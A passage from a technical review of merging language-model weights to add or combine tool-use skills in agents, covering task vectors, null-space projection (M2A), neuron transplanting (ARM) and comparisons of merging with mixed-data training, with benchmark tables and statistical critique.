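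The reward in step 2 shows what training could have put into the vector. The model earned 0.1 for each call that worked and lost 0.1 for each that failed. It lost 0.2 for breaking the format or inventing a function, and 0.5 for running out of turns before finishing. GPT-4.1 then judged the whole attempt and added up to 1 point for solving the task. Much of this scoring encourages habits that apply to any tool, so it makes sense that the training would help outside Movies.

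The target models succeeded on an average of 21.9% of tasks with SFT alone and 32.2% with the vector, and success rates rose in all 20 task categories. The categories are small, with 189 test tasks in total and as few as three in some. In the SMS category, for example, the rise from 0% to 11.1% was one success in nine attempts, from three tasks run three times each. The improvement across all 20 categories is therefore better evidence than the result in any single one. If the vector had no effect and the categories varied independently, the chance of all 20 improving would be about one in a million. The merged models still failed on about two thirds of the tasks.

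*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) uses the similar term "tool vector" for an average of a model's internal activity on example requests, rather than a weight difference. This average can be used to steer which tool the model chooses without changing its weights.

### When to add the vector, and what RL would have achieved

Tang and colleagues investigated two further questions using LooGLE, a dataset of questions about long documents. The model learns the documents through SFT and then must answer from memory. The table shows accuracy on ten documents and how long RL took per document on eight A100 processors.

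| Method | Accuracy | RL time per target document |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the target documents only | 32.9% | none |
| Source RL model, then SFT on the target documents | 30.3% | none |
| Vector added before the target SFT | 36.5% | none |
| Vector added after the target SFT | 44.6% | none |
| Target SFT, then 25 steps of RL | 38.2% | 33 minutes |
| Target SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 41.2% | 52 minutes |
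| Target SFT, then 75 steps of RL | 44.0% | 72 minutes |
| Target SFT, then 100 steps of RL | 46.2% | 91 minutes |

The vector worked much better when the team added it last, after all the target's training had finished. If SFT made the same change wherever it started, the order wouldn't matter, because base + vector + SFT change is the same sum either way. The eight-point gap means that SFT on top of the vector either undoes part of it or makes different changes from those it makes to the base model. Huang and colleagues had also found that adding the chat skill after training worked better than adding it before.

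Adding the vector worked about as well as 75 steps of RL on the target documents and fell 1.6 points short of 100 steps. That is impressive for a few minutes of arithmetic, but accuracy was still rising when the RL runs stopped, so we don't know how far ahead RL would have finished with more steps. The ten documents were also a favourable sample, because the vector raised accuracy by 11.7 points on them but by only 8.0 points on all 50 test documents, from 30.1% to 38.1%.

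None of these comparisons used tools. Recalling a fact from a document takes one answer, while a ToolBench task may take several tool calls and include an error. So we can't assume that a Movies vector would also come within two points of RL on email tools, for example.

For the document tasks, the team also built the vector in rounds. In each round they trained a fresh copy by SFT on new documents, added the previous vector, continued with RL, and subtracted the SFT model's weights again. This is meant to remove changes tied to particular documents. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, two rounds of 50 passages raised accuracy from 39.7% to 56.9% when the model had to learn one passage at a time. A single round of 100 passages reached 49.9%. But when the model had to learn 200 passages at once, two rounds were no better than one (58.7% against 58.9% for a single round of 50).

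### Are knowledge and skill separate in the weights?

Tang and colleagues explain their results by arguing that SFT and RL change the weights in separate directions, with SFT storing knowledge and RL storing skill. The cosine similarity between the two changes was practically zero on ToolBench (−0.0020), LooGLE (−0.0018) and SQuAD (−0.0019).

They support this with a short derivation. Suppose a layer receives an input x, SFT has changed its weights by A, and RL has changed them by B. The two changes alter the layer's output by xA and xB. If the inputs are centred on zero and spread equally in all directions with variance σ², then

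E[(xA) · (xB)] = σ² ⟨A, B⟩

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If A and B are at right angles, this sum is zero, so the two effects on the output do not overlap on average.

The assumption about the inputs is weak because inputs inside real language models usually favour some directions heavily. Two skills can therefore interfere with each other even when their weight changes are at right angles. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and the weight changes are A = (1, 1) and B = (1, −1), which are at right angles. A changes the output by x₁ + x₂, and B changes it by x₁ − x₂. If x₂ is nearly always zero, both changes nearly always equal x₁.

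Almost any two unrelated weight changes should also have a cosine near zero. To address this objection, Tang and colleagues compared changes from the same kind of training on LooGLE. Two SFT changes from different documents had a cosine of 0.031, and two RL changes had 0.026. These are more than ten times larger than the cosines between SFT and RL changes, so the two kinds of training do differ.

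But 0.026 is still very close to zero. Cosine similarity seems a poor guide to what a weight change does, because the vector did transfer, as measured by success rates. If a low cosine meant that two changes store different things, RL on two sets of documents would have taught almost entirely different skills, and the claim that the vector holds one general skill would be doubtful.

### What the ToolBench result proves

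The result is good evidence that RL on one set of tools can help a model use others. It is much weaker evidence that a weight difference can turn a model without tool use into an agent, because Tang and colleagues added the difference from a better agent to models that were already weak agents. Before the merge, every target had learned its own category's functions and had been trained on the format with recorded agent sessions.

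A vector made by subtracting the SFT model from the RL model leaves out what SFT taught, which is often most of tool use. In *ACLArena*, Wang and colleagues gave their base model SFT before RL on agent tasks because it could not make structured tool calls at all. They found that SFT made broad changes that established valid behaviour, while RL made smaller changes that refined it. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), Qwen3-32B scored 21.0% on multi-turn function calling before SFT, 38.1% after SFT and 42.9% after RL. SFT therefore produced 17 of the 22 points gained, and 12 of 19 in Russian.

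A PaST vector may still contain some of the call format, because the reward penalized badly formed calls. Tang and colleagues do not report how much of the ten-point gain came from better-formed calls and how much from better decisions, such as stopping when an account turns out to be private.

The donor and the targets were also unusually well matched, because they started from the same instruction-tuned model and went through the same SFT procedure. A developer who downloads a donor would rarely have such a close match. During RL, GPT-4o-mini simulated the tools, and these simulated tools never time out and always follow their documentation, so the resulting vector might help less with real services.

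The target model's SFT data included tool documentation and recorded agent sessions, which someone inspecting training runs could find. So although PaST removes the need for a second RL run, it does not show that adding a weight difference can turn a model with no tool data in its training history into an agent.

### Tests on models without tool training

Few experiments of that kind exist. The closest is in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, a Meta study by Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025). They subtracted the weights of the Llama 3 base model from those of Llama 3 Instruct and added the difference to the base model of the next version, Llama 3.1, which had been through no SFT or RL. The table gives scores on two function-calling tests, API-Bank and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

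| Test and model size | Llama 3.1 base | Donor (Llama 3 Instruct) | Base plus difference | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, 8 billion | 24.8 | 48.9 | 51.9 | 82.1 |
| API-Bank, 70 billion | 13.3 | 85.2 | 82.9 | 90.0 |
| BFCL, 8 billion | no score | 60.1 | 60.9 | 67.9 |
| BFCL, 70 billion | no score | 76.8 | 77.7 | 77.9 |

In all four cases, the merged model scored within about three points of the donor, so adding a weight difference can give tool calling to a model that had never learned it. But the merged model gained only the ability the donor had. On API-Bank, the small merged model scored 30 points below the official Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta had trained more thoroughly.

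The base model with 70 billion weights did worse on API-Bank than the one with 8 billion. It also scored only 1.3 on GSM8K, while the smaller one scored 50.0. A model that size can surely do school mathematics, so it was probably failing to answer in the expected format. Some of the rise from the base score of 13.3 to 82.9 must have the same cause. The gain is still useful, because calling tools depends largely on using the right format, but it doesn't show that the vector contains much skill at planning.

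Cao and colleagues also propose predicting a merged model's score by adding the donor's gain over its own base to the new base model's score. This formula explained over 99% of the variation across more than 500 measurements for each model size. On API-Bank, though, it predicts 13.3 + (85.2 − 37.9) = 60.6 for the large model, 22 points below the actual result. The donor's own score of 85.2 was much closer. The overall fit is so close partly because the scores range from near 0 to near 100, which makes an error of this size hard to notice.

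Cao and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to adding new abilities to a specialist model. They continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 on documents from a new domain, then added Llama 3.1's own instruct difference. The merged models answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the new domain, while the official models answered none. Most general skills were almost unchanged, but tool calling declined more than anything else they measured. On BFCL, the small merged model scored 56.5 compared with 67.9 for the official version, and the large one scored 71.3 compared with 75.7. A good average score after a merge can therefore hide a loss in tool use. Cao and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the decline, including imperfect transfer, variation in the test set-up and the way they ended the continued pretraining.

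These differences come from all of Meta's training after the base stage, including instruction following, safety and mathematics, so they don't show whether the tool-use part would work alone. Both benchmarks also mainly test whether a model writes the right calls, not whether it can finish a task of twenty steps.

In the Search-R1 merge, Wang, Xu and colleagues used a narrower donor, trained on a single tool, and the merged model still searched and answered more accurately. Together with the Llama results, this makes it plausible that an agent's full task vector, including its SFT, could give tool use to a specialist that never had it. A proper test would add a function-calling vector to such a specialist, compare the result with adding a random vector of the same size and with SFT on the target, and measure success on long tasks with real tools.

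Hobbyists have tried something similar. One public model, *llama2-7b-function-calling-slerp*, blends the Llama 2 base model with a function-calling version of Llama 2, in proportions that vary from layer to layer. Its page lists scores for general knowledge, common sense and mathematics, but none for function calling. The documentation of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, warns in *Tool Calling* that the merged Hermes 2 Theta models have degraded tool calls "due to the merge step in their creation".

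## Can an agent be merged with a reasoning model and still use its tools?

An agent can still use its tools after merging, but the result depends heavily on the method. In the main study, Wang, Zhou and colleagues merged a coding agent with a model trained for long mathematical reasoning. Every merged model still used tools, but most took far fewer steps than the original agent, and one solved only half as many problems. Before merging, the team's own method, M2A, removes the part of the reasoning vector that would affect the agent as it starts or finishes a tool call. The resulting model solved more problems than the original agent and took as many steps.

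### Why long reasoning can hurt an agent

A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so a model can reason for thousands of words and answer once, but a coding agent has to open a file to learn what is in it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that agents that reason too little explore superficially and repeat tool calls, while agents that reason too long start to assume things about their environment instead of checking them. The study found no single prompt that fixed both problems for every family of models, which is one reason to try changing the weights.

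Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, examined 4,018 recorded agent sessions on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues. They had a language model score each session from 0 to 10 for how much the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of feedback. High-scoring agents kept planning without acting, issued dependent commands without waiting for the results, or stopped because of a predicted outcome they never tested. Reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as other models, and agents with higher scores tended to solve fewer issues.

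This is a correlation, and difficult issues might cause both the overthinking and the failures. More reasoning can also help. OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of the issues at high reasoning effort and 21.0% at low. But when Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3%. Choosing at random would have given about 21%, so lower scores are associated with success even among attempts by the same model.

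### What plain merging did to a coding agent

The coding agent was Qwen3-8B-Base after SFT. The reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by training the same base on the written reasoning of a much larger model. Wang and colleagues also trained a joint model on 30,000 coding sessions and 30,000 mathematics solutions to see whether ordinary training could combine the two skills.

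Each model attempted the 500 issues of SWE-Bench Verified three times, with up to 400 steps per attempt. The team deleted each repository's history so no model could look up the real fix.

| Model | Issues solved | Reasoning tokens per step | Steps per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 44.0% | 253 | 175 |
| Reasoning model | 0.2% | 1,801 | 9 |
| Joint SFT | 41.1% | 347 | 150 |
| Task arithmetic | 47.6% | 837 | 87 |
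| SLERP | 47.2% | 747 | 88 |
| TIES | 39.0% | 495 | 112 |
| DARE | 22.0% | 1,219 | 69 |
| RAIN-Merging | 43.2% | 263 | 170 |
| M2A | 51.2% | 327 | 178 |

Task arithmetic and SLERP improved the agent somewhat, but they tripled its reasoning per step and halved its number of steps. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 73,000 reasoning tokens per issue after task arithmetic, compared with 44,000 before. Wang and colleagues attribute these changes to the reasoning model having learned to finish a problem in one response, so that adding its task vector partly overrides the agent's tendency to act and then read the result.

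The explanation fits the DARE merge, which reasoned longest, took the fewest steps of any merged model and did worst. But the number of steps can't fully explain the results, because the TIES merge took more steps than the task-arithmetic merge and solved fewer issues. Merging may also have made the edits worse. DARE may also have failed because it works only when fine-tuning has changed the weights very little, and the reasoning vector was larger than the agent vector in many layers.

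Plain merges were also hard to control. With a small merge coefficient, the agent's reasoning stayed about as short as before. Above a narrow range of useful values, its reasoning jumped to nearly the maximum response length of 81,920 tokens, and its success rate collapsed.

Joint SFT did worse than the agent alone, scoring between 39.2% and 41.1% whether it was trained for two, three, four or five passes through the data. This suggests that mixing the two kinds of data doesn't combine the skills well. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, though, because the joint model's mathematics examples came from a different dataset than the one used to train DeepSeek's model.

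### Removing the part that disturbs tool calls

The idea behind M2A comes from *RAIN-Merging*, in which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out to make a reasoning model better at following instructions. They found that the reasoning and instruction vectors were nearly at right angles throughout the network, with similarities below 0.1. Even so, a plain merge could stop the model from writing the marker that ends its reasoning, so that the reasoning ran into the answer. They therefore protected the network's internal activity at those markers.

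Suppose that a layer receives the input h when the model reaches a marker. Adding a change Δ to the layer's weights changes its output by Δh. The aim is to find a new change Δ̂ that has no effect on any marker input but otherwise stays as close as possible to Δ. If the columns of a matrix Q are unit vectors at right angles to each other that span all the marker inputs, the solution is

Δ̂ = Δ(I − QQᵀ)

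where I is the identity matrix. Any marker input can be written as h = Qa for some list of numbers a. Since QᵀQ = I,

Δ̂h = ΔQa − ΔQQᵀQa = ΔQa − ΔQa = 0

This is called null-space projection, because it keeps only the part of the change that has zero effect on the protected inputs.

For example, take a layer with two inputs and one output. Its input at a tool-call marker is h = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the reasoning vector would change its weights by Δ = (2, 1). At the marker, the output would shift by 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The projection subtracts 2h from Δ, which leaves

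Δ̂ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The table shows how much the output shifts for three inputs, and compares projection with simply halving the merge coefficient.

| Input to the layer | Full change | Half the change | Projected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the marker: (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| At right angles to it: (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Between the two: (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

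Halving the coefficient weakens the reasoning change for every input and still disturbs the tool call. Projection preserves the tool call and keeps the full change for inputs at right angles to the marker input. However, an input that partly resembles the marker input loses more than half of the change, as the last row shows. If a second marker input pointed in a different direction, the two would span the whole plane and the projection would remove everything. A real layer has thousands of inputs, so more directions can be protected before this happens, but protecting more situations still leaves less of the reasoning vector.

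Huang and colleagues also argue that this should preserve the model's behaviour at the markers. If the merge shifts the scores from which the model computes its next-word probabilities by a small amount u, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities (a measure of how much they differ) is at most about ‖u‖²/8. Keeping u small at the markers therefore keeps the probabilities there almost unchanged. In a whole network the protection is only approximate, because the merge still changes how the model processes the rest of the text, and this affects the inputs that later layers receive at the markers.

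M2A adapts the method to agents in four steps:

1. Run the coding agent on about 300 practice tasks and sample 100 individual steps. Record each layer's inputs around the markers that open and close the agent's reasoning and its tool calls, including five neighbouring tokens.
2. Project the reasoning vector so that it has no effect on these inputs.
3. Rescale it in each layer by β × ‖agent vector‖ / ‖reasoning vector‖, using the sizes before projection. With β = 1, the reasoning change is then no larger than the agent change in any layer.
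4. Skip the layers in which the cosine similarity between the two vectors is below average (about 0.03). This leaves layers 14 to 28 of the model's 36.

The procedure took about two hours on eight H200 processors, compared with about 30 hours on 32 of them to train the agent.

The table of results shows that a merge must add enough reasoning as well as protect the agent's behaviour. RAIN-Merging kept the agent's behaviour but added too little reasoning to improve its success rate. M2A raised reasoning from 253 to 327 tokens per step, while the number of steps stayed about the same. Its merged agent searched more before its first edit (25.3 searches instead of 19.5) and made fewer edits overall (16.7 instead of 20.1).

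On one issue from Sphinx, a documentation tool, the original agent kept searching related files until it ran out of room for more text. The merged agent worked out that one part of the program wrote "returns" where another looked for "return", changed the check and ran the tests. Wang and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the difference, so it is weak evidence of how often such fixes happen.

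The coefficient β was also much easier to control than in a plain merge. Reasoning length rose steadily with β, and the best results came from values between about 0.8 and 1.2. Above that range, the agent reasoned more without solving more issues, and more of its attempts ran out of space.

### How reliable is the improvement?

Wang and colleagues tuned the merge coefficients of task arithmetic, SLERP, TIES and DARE on SWE-Bench Verified and reported the best result for each. This makes those four scores somewhat too high, which alone would make M2A's lead look smaller than it is. But they also compared M2A's settings on the same 500 issues, and its 51.2% is the best score in their comparisons of layers, neighbouring tokens and sources of calibration data. None of the five scores therefore comes from a separate test set.

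Most of the alternative settings made little difference. For instance, using only failed practice sessions for calibration gave 50.6%, and recording ten neighbouring tokens instead of five gave 49.5%. The choice of layers had a larger effect. Merging layers 16 to 25 gave 45.6%, but adding layer 15 raised the score to 49.6%, and it is hard to see why one layer should add four points. If the results are that erratic, M2A's lead of 3.6 points over task arithmetic is not secure. Its gain of 7.2 points, or 36 issues, over the unmerged agent is more convincing.

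When the team left out the projection but kept the other steps, including the rescaling and choice of layers, the merged model did only slightly better than the original agent. This supports their explanation, since most of the gain depended on the projection.

The team also tried the methods in four other settings. Two used the same issues and Qwen3-8B agent but different scaffolds, the software that carries out an agent's requests. The third used an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, and the fourth was GAIA, a test for general assistants that includes finding information and working with files. The table gives success rates in percent.

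| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, OpenHands | Qwen3-8B, Mini-SWE-Agent | Qwen3-8B, R2E | Qwen3-8B, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.6 | 42.6 | 46.6 | 73.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 21.0 | 43.5 | 48.7 | 66.1 |
| SLERP | 21.8 | 33.8 | 46.8 | 26.7 |
| TIES | 20.6 | 38.6 | 47.0 | 66.7 |
| DARE | 12.6 | 23.8 | 34.6 | 40.6 |
| RAIN-Merging | 20.4 | 35.8 | 46.8 | 69.1 |
| M2A | 23.0 | 46.4 | 49.8 | 78.8 |

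M2A did best in all four settings, without recalibration for the other scaffolds. That is better evidence than another score on the original set-up. But with those scaffolds it beat the agent by only 3.8 and 3.2 points, about half the original gain. With R2E, it beat task arithmetic by 1.1 points, or about five issues.

The gains from a plain merge may not carry over from one scaffold to another. SLERP improved the Qwen3-8B agent by about three points with OpenHands but made it almost nine points worse with Mini-SWE-Agent on the same issues.

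All the plain merges lowered the score on GAIA. Task arithmetic lowered it by seven points, although it had helped with coding. M2A raised the score by 5.5 points and increased the average number of steps from 13.7 to 19.2. The percentages match a test of 165 questions, the size of GAIA's public validation set, so M2A probably answered nine more questions correctly, which is too few to be confident about the gain. The losses from SLERP and DARE are far too large to be chance.

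Step counts again explain only part of the result. The task-arithmetic and SLERP merges took about the same number of steps on GAIA (11.0 and 11.6), but their scores were almost 40 points apart. The SLERP merge also produced less reasoning per step, so its problem was not simply that it thought too much and acted too little.

### Did the reasoning model become an agent?

The same merges can be read from the other side, as attempts to add agent skill to a reasoning model. Seen this way, task arithmetic took a model that solved 0.2% of issues and produced one that solved 47.6%. If the whole reasoning vector were present, this would be strong evidence that adding weights can turn a non-agent into an agent. With a coefficient α on the reasoning vector, however, the merged model is

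θ₀ + τ_agent + ατ_reason = θ_reason + τ_agent − (1 − α)τ_reason

The last term disappears only when α = 1. When α = 0.5, the merge also removes half of what the reasoning model learned. Wang and colleagues graph their coefficient tests but don't state the best-performing coefficients in the text. Since the plain merges collapsed above a narrow range of coefficients, the best task-arithmetic merge may have contained much less than the full reasoning vector.

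M2A is even further from the reasoning model. It adds nothing from that model in 21 of the 36 layers, and it rescales and projects what it adds in the other 15. It includes the full agent vector, which alone takes the base model to 44.0%. So M2A does not show that a reasoning model can learn to use tools and still reason as it did before.

It is also unclear whether the reasoning model, which solved about one issue in 500, lacked the skill to fix software or the ability to write requests in the expected format. There is some reason to suspect the format, because NVIDIA notes that the model has the architecture of Qwen3-8B but the tokenizer configuration of DeepSeek-R1-0528. A tokenizer splits text into the pieces a model reads, and its configuration can include the markers that separate turns and tool calls. Wang and colleagues ran every model with the same chat template, adapted from Qwen3's,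 so the reasoning model probably had to work with unfamiliar markers.

The model's early stops also fit this suspicion. It averaged nine steps and about 17,000 reasoning tokens per issue, far below the limit of 262,144 tokens of text, so long reasoning didn't usually use up the available space. The model may have written tool calls that the software couldn't read, or it may have treated the task as finished too early, as did some of the agents in Cuadron and colleagues' study.

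But the right format alone would probably not have brought the reasoning model anywhere near 44%. The unmerged Llama agent had learned to work through coding tasks in the same scaffold and still solved only 17.6%. SWE-agent-LM-7B, another small model fine-tuned on coding sessions, scored 15.2%. Both come from different base models, so they give only a rough idea of how much format helps, but they suggest that most of the gap between the reasoning model and the agent came from missing skill. Wang and colleagues could have tested this more directly by running the reasoning model with its own template, counting its invalid calls, and giving a copy just enough SFT to learn the format.

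Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RCP-Merging*, designed a merge that protects the reasoning model instead. They wanted to combine long reasoning with knowledge of medicine or finance, and found that existing methods often produced gibberish. Their merged model is

θ₀ + τ_reason + λ(M ⊙ τ_domain)

where M is a list of ones and zeros that accepts or rejects each of the specialist's weight changes (⊙ means multiplying entry by entry). To choose M, they run example problems through the models and use gradients to estimate how much each weight matters for reasoning and for the specialist subject. They don't use the gradients to train the model. A change to a weight passes only if its estimated benefit to the subject outweighs the harm to reasoning on most of the examples.

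When applied to medicine, the method averaged 9.5% better than the best earlier method across eight benchmarks of medicine, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The merged model also beat the medical specialist on two medical question sets, by 4.5% and 0.7%. None of these benchmarks involves working through a task with tools. But the formula keeps the reasoning vector at full strength, so replacing the medical vector with an agent vector would be a much fairer test of whether a reasoning model can gain tool use through merging.

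## Can several specialised agents be merged into one general agent?

Several specialised agents can be merged into one that does about as well, on average, as using the best specialist for each test, but even when the average is good, the merged agent has often lost much of one skill. A developer who has the training data for every skill can instead train one model on all of it, which works better than merging for some difficult tasks. The best merges come close and preserve more of the model's ability in mathematics and programming.

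Most of the evidence here concerns agents trained by SFT. Agents trained by RL, the subject of *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, may merge differently.

### How ARM merges three agents

To merge their three Qwen3-8B agents (for customer service, office software, and operating-system and shopping tasks), Feng and colleagues used a method called ARM (Agent-Role Merging). It works on neurons, the units inside a layer. Each neuron has some weights that determine how strongly it responds to the layer's input, and others that determine how its response changes the layer's output. The method has three steps:

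1. Build candidates. Merge the agents in six standard ways, including averaging, task arithmetic and TIES.
2. Choose one. Run recorded sessions through the specialists and the candidates, and note which neurons respond most strongly at the critical places, such as tool calls in customer service or the final answer in office tasks. Keep the candidate whose most active neurons best match those of the specialists.
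3. Copy in missing neurons. Find the benchmarks on which this candidate is weak. For each, take the specialist's most active neurons, leave out any that the candidate relies on for another benchmark, and copy the rest into the candidate with all their weights.

To measure the match in step 2, ARM divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either set:

overlap = |S_specialist ∩ S_candidate| / |S_specialist ∪ S_candidate|

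If two sets of 100 neurons share 60, the overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43. For the Qwen3-8B agents, ranking the candidates by this score gave almost the same order as ranking them by benchmark results (a rank correlation of 0.986), and averaging came first in both. Computing the score took about 12 hours on one processor, and the rest of the merge took less than 20 minutes. For most benchmarks, the team copied only 2–3% of the neurons.

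The table gives results on six benchmarks. τ-bench is the customer-service test. The last two benchmarks, database queries and household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, were new to all three agents.

| Model | WebShop | Operating system | τ-bench | OfficeBench | Database | ALFWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before agent training | 30.5 | 13.2 | 32.0 | 2.9 | 41.3 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
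| Best specialist on each benchmark | 64.8 | 29.2 | 43.8 | 37.5 | 45.7 | 44.0 | 44.2 |
| Averaging | 63.8 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 49.8 | 44.7 | 46.0 | 41.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 61.8 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 15.5 | 38.3 | 10.0 | 29.3 |
| ARM | 62.9 | 35.4 | 28.5 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 44.6 |

ARM's merged model scores 0.4 points higher on average than the best of three specialists on each benchmark, but this lead is too small to mean much. ALFWorld has only 50 tasks, and ARM solved two more than the best specialist. Without those two, its average would fall below the best specialists' 44.2. On the four benchmarks that the agents had trained for, ARM averaged 42.9 and the best specialists 43.8.

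The average score also doesn't show how poorly ARM did in customer service. It kept only two thirds of the specialist's τ-bench score and did worse than Qwen3-8B had before any agent training. The other two agents, which together make up two thirds of the averaged weights, had lost much of their customer-service skill during their own training, and this probably explains most of the loss. Averaging lost 25 points, and copying neurons recovered 9 of them.

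Merging can also improve on a specialist's performance. Plain averaging scored 49.8 on OfficeBench, 12 points above the office specialist, so the other agents' training must have been useful there. ARM lost some of this gain when it copied in neurons for other tasks.

Task arithmetic did badly on OfficeBench and ALFWorld, but Feng and colleagues ran it with default settings. Tuning the coefficient might have improved its results, as it did in the image tests and in the merge of a coding agent with a reasoning model.

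The team repeated the experiment with agents based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. ARM averaged 45.7, compared with 41.2 for the best specialist on each benchmark. All of this lead came from the database test, where ARM scored 51.3 and the best specialist 37.7, and ALFWorld, where they scored 68.0 and 44.0. But the original model had scored 50.3 and 58.0 on these tests before the specialised training, so much of the gain came from undoing damage done by that training. Model Stock, which stays close to the original weights when the agents disagree, averaged 43.5 without copying any neurons.

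### Why a small error can ruin a long task

The software that carries out an agent's tool calls may reject a whole request because of one misplaced quotation mark, which a person reading an answer could ignore.

Feng and colleagues give an example from OfficeBench in which the agent had to find the top three students in a spreadsheet and schedule meetings with them. Before the team copied in any neurons, the merged agent wrote its command as quoted text inside another command, and the software rejected it. The agent then tried to report that it was stuck, using the same faulty format, and failed the task. After the team copied in the neurons, the agent read the spreadsheet and created the three meetings.

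In these tests with the Qwen2.5 agents, the number of office tasks with an unreadable final output fell from nine to five out of 106. The OfficeBench score rose from 36.4 to 40.3, a gain of about four tasks. Better formatting could therefore account for the entire gain, although Feng and colleagues don't report whether the same four tasks were involved.

Errors matter more as tasks get longer. If each call is valid with probability p, and one invalid call ends the task, the chance of completing n calls is pⁿ. An agent that formats 99% of its calls correctly would get through 82% of twenty-call tasks and 61% of fifty-call tasks. An agent that formats 95% correctly would get through only 36% of twenty-call tasks. A single-call test would hardly distinguish the two agents.

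Most software instead returns an error message, so the agent can try again. A merge can also damage the agent's ability to recover from errors. In one τ-bench task, a merged agent cancelled a flight reservation and then tried to book a new one with the wrong payment amount. It received an error and repeated the failing call many times.

A merged agent can also take a valid action that is wrong for the task. *AgentPatch* (Shao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) merged three agents that work with images: one searches for information, one operates phone and computer screens, and one zooms in on details of pictures. On a phone task, the merged agent found the right file but tapped it instead of pressing and holding. This opened a menu for choosing an app, and the agent never got back to the task. In another case, it wrote a note correctly but stopped without saving it.

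In that study, too, the averages looked better than the individual results. The best standard merge averaged 54.5 across six benchmarks, compared with 47.4 for the best single agent. But the screen-control agent had scored 71.2 on Android tasks and 28.5 on desktop tasks, while the merged agent scored 59.2 and 17.7. Shao and colleagues' own method, which copies back some of the screen-control agent's weight changes, raised the merged scores to 63.6 and 19.0, but the desktop score was still about a third below the screen-control agent's.

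*BACAM* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme losses. One of the four agents in its Llama experiment had learned tool use by SFT, and the other three had learned shopping, searching and household tasks by RL. The tool agent solved 51 of 100 multi-turn tool tasks, while the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 6. The twelve standard merging methods all produced agents that solved none. A task counts as solved only if every turn passes, so a merged agent could retain much of the skill and still score zero.

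Li and colleagues recovered most of the loss, solving 41 tasks. They had the merged agent attempt tasks, compared its word probabilities with those of the specialists, and used gradients to learn a separate merge coefficient for every weight, which is closer to further training than to arithmetic on the weights of finished models.

### Merging compared with training on mixed data

ARM's evaluation doesn't compare merging with the obvious alternative of training one agent on all the recorded sessions. Companies have already merged agents in their own systems, but *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a controlled comparison, using the same data and starting model for both approaches.

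They trained three agents by supervised fine-tuning, each on 4,500 recorded sessions. The web agent searches the internet and visits pages. The document agent searches and reads parts of a long document, including its tables and images. The retrieval agent looks up passages in a fixed copy of Wikipedia and gives short answers. They then merged these agents with 26 methods, and separately trained one model on all 13,500 sessions.

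They did this in three settings. In two, they trained all the weights of a Qwen3 model, one with 30 billion weights and the other with 4 billion. In the third, they trained the larger model with LoRA, which learns only a small, low-rank change to each weight matrix. Eight benchmarks tested the three skills, and two more tested mathematics and programming.

To summarise the results, Yan and colleagues gave each method a composite score. For each benchmark, they took a method's score x, subtracted the average μ of the methods tested, divided by the standard deviation σ, and squeezed the result into the range from 0 to 1:

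s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − μ)/σ))

They averaged these values within each of the three skills and combined the averages with a geometric mean, the cube root of their product:

G = 100 × (S_web × S_document × S_retrieval)^(1/3)

A method that is exactly average on every benchmark gets 50. The geometric mean penalises a method that fails at one skill, which is sensible for a general agent. For example, the values 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

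| Method | 30B, all weights | 4B, all weights | 30B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on mixed data | 71.06 | 71.92 | 67.30 |
| RegMean++ | 67.46 | 70.21 | 70.19 |
| WUDI | 66.23 | 63.32 | 8.50 |
| TSV-Merge | 62.74 | 54.21 | 12.18 |
| CAT Merging | 57.51 | 65.12 | 63.86 |
| AdaMerging | 57.38 | 10.46 | 21.44 |
| Averaging | 53.03 | 60.02 | 55.64 |
| ISO-CTS | 4.77 | 10.73 | not tested |

Mixed training and RegMean++, a merging method that uses calibration data to match the outputs of each layer, were the two best methods in all three settings. Yan and colleagues conclude that a well-designed merge can perform as well as mixed training.

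ISO-CTS, a relative of Iso-C, scored zero or close to it on all eight agent benchmarks with the 30B model, and the merged model could no longer solve any mathematics problems. Yan and colleagues think that evening out the directions of the weight changes suppresses the important ones and amplifies noise. WUDI and TSV-Merge, which also look for conflicts between directions, did well on the fully trained 30B model but failed with LoRA. The team suggests that LoRA changes from separate runs have few directions in common, so these methods discard directions that an agent needs, but it didn't test this explanation directly.

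AdaMerging collapsed on the smaller model. It learns its coefficients by making the merged model's predictions more confident on unlabelled examples, which does not ensure that the predictions are correct.

Plain averaging never caused performance to collapse, but it did poorly on retrieval. Answer length may be part of the reason. The retrieval benchmarks are scored by comparing a short answer's wording with the correct answer's. The web and document agents had learned to write much longer answers, and a correct answer inside a long sentence would lose marks.

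### Does the best merge really match mixed training?

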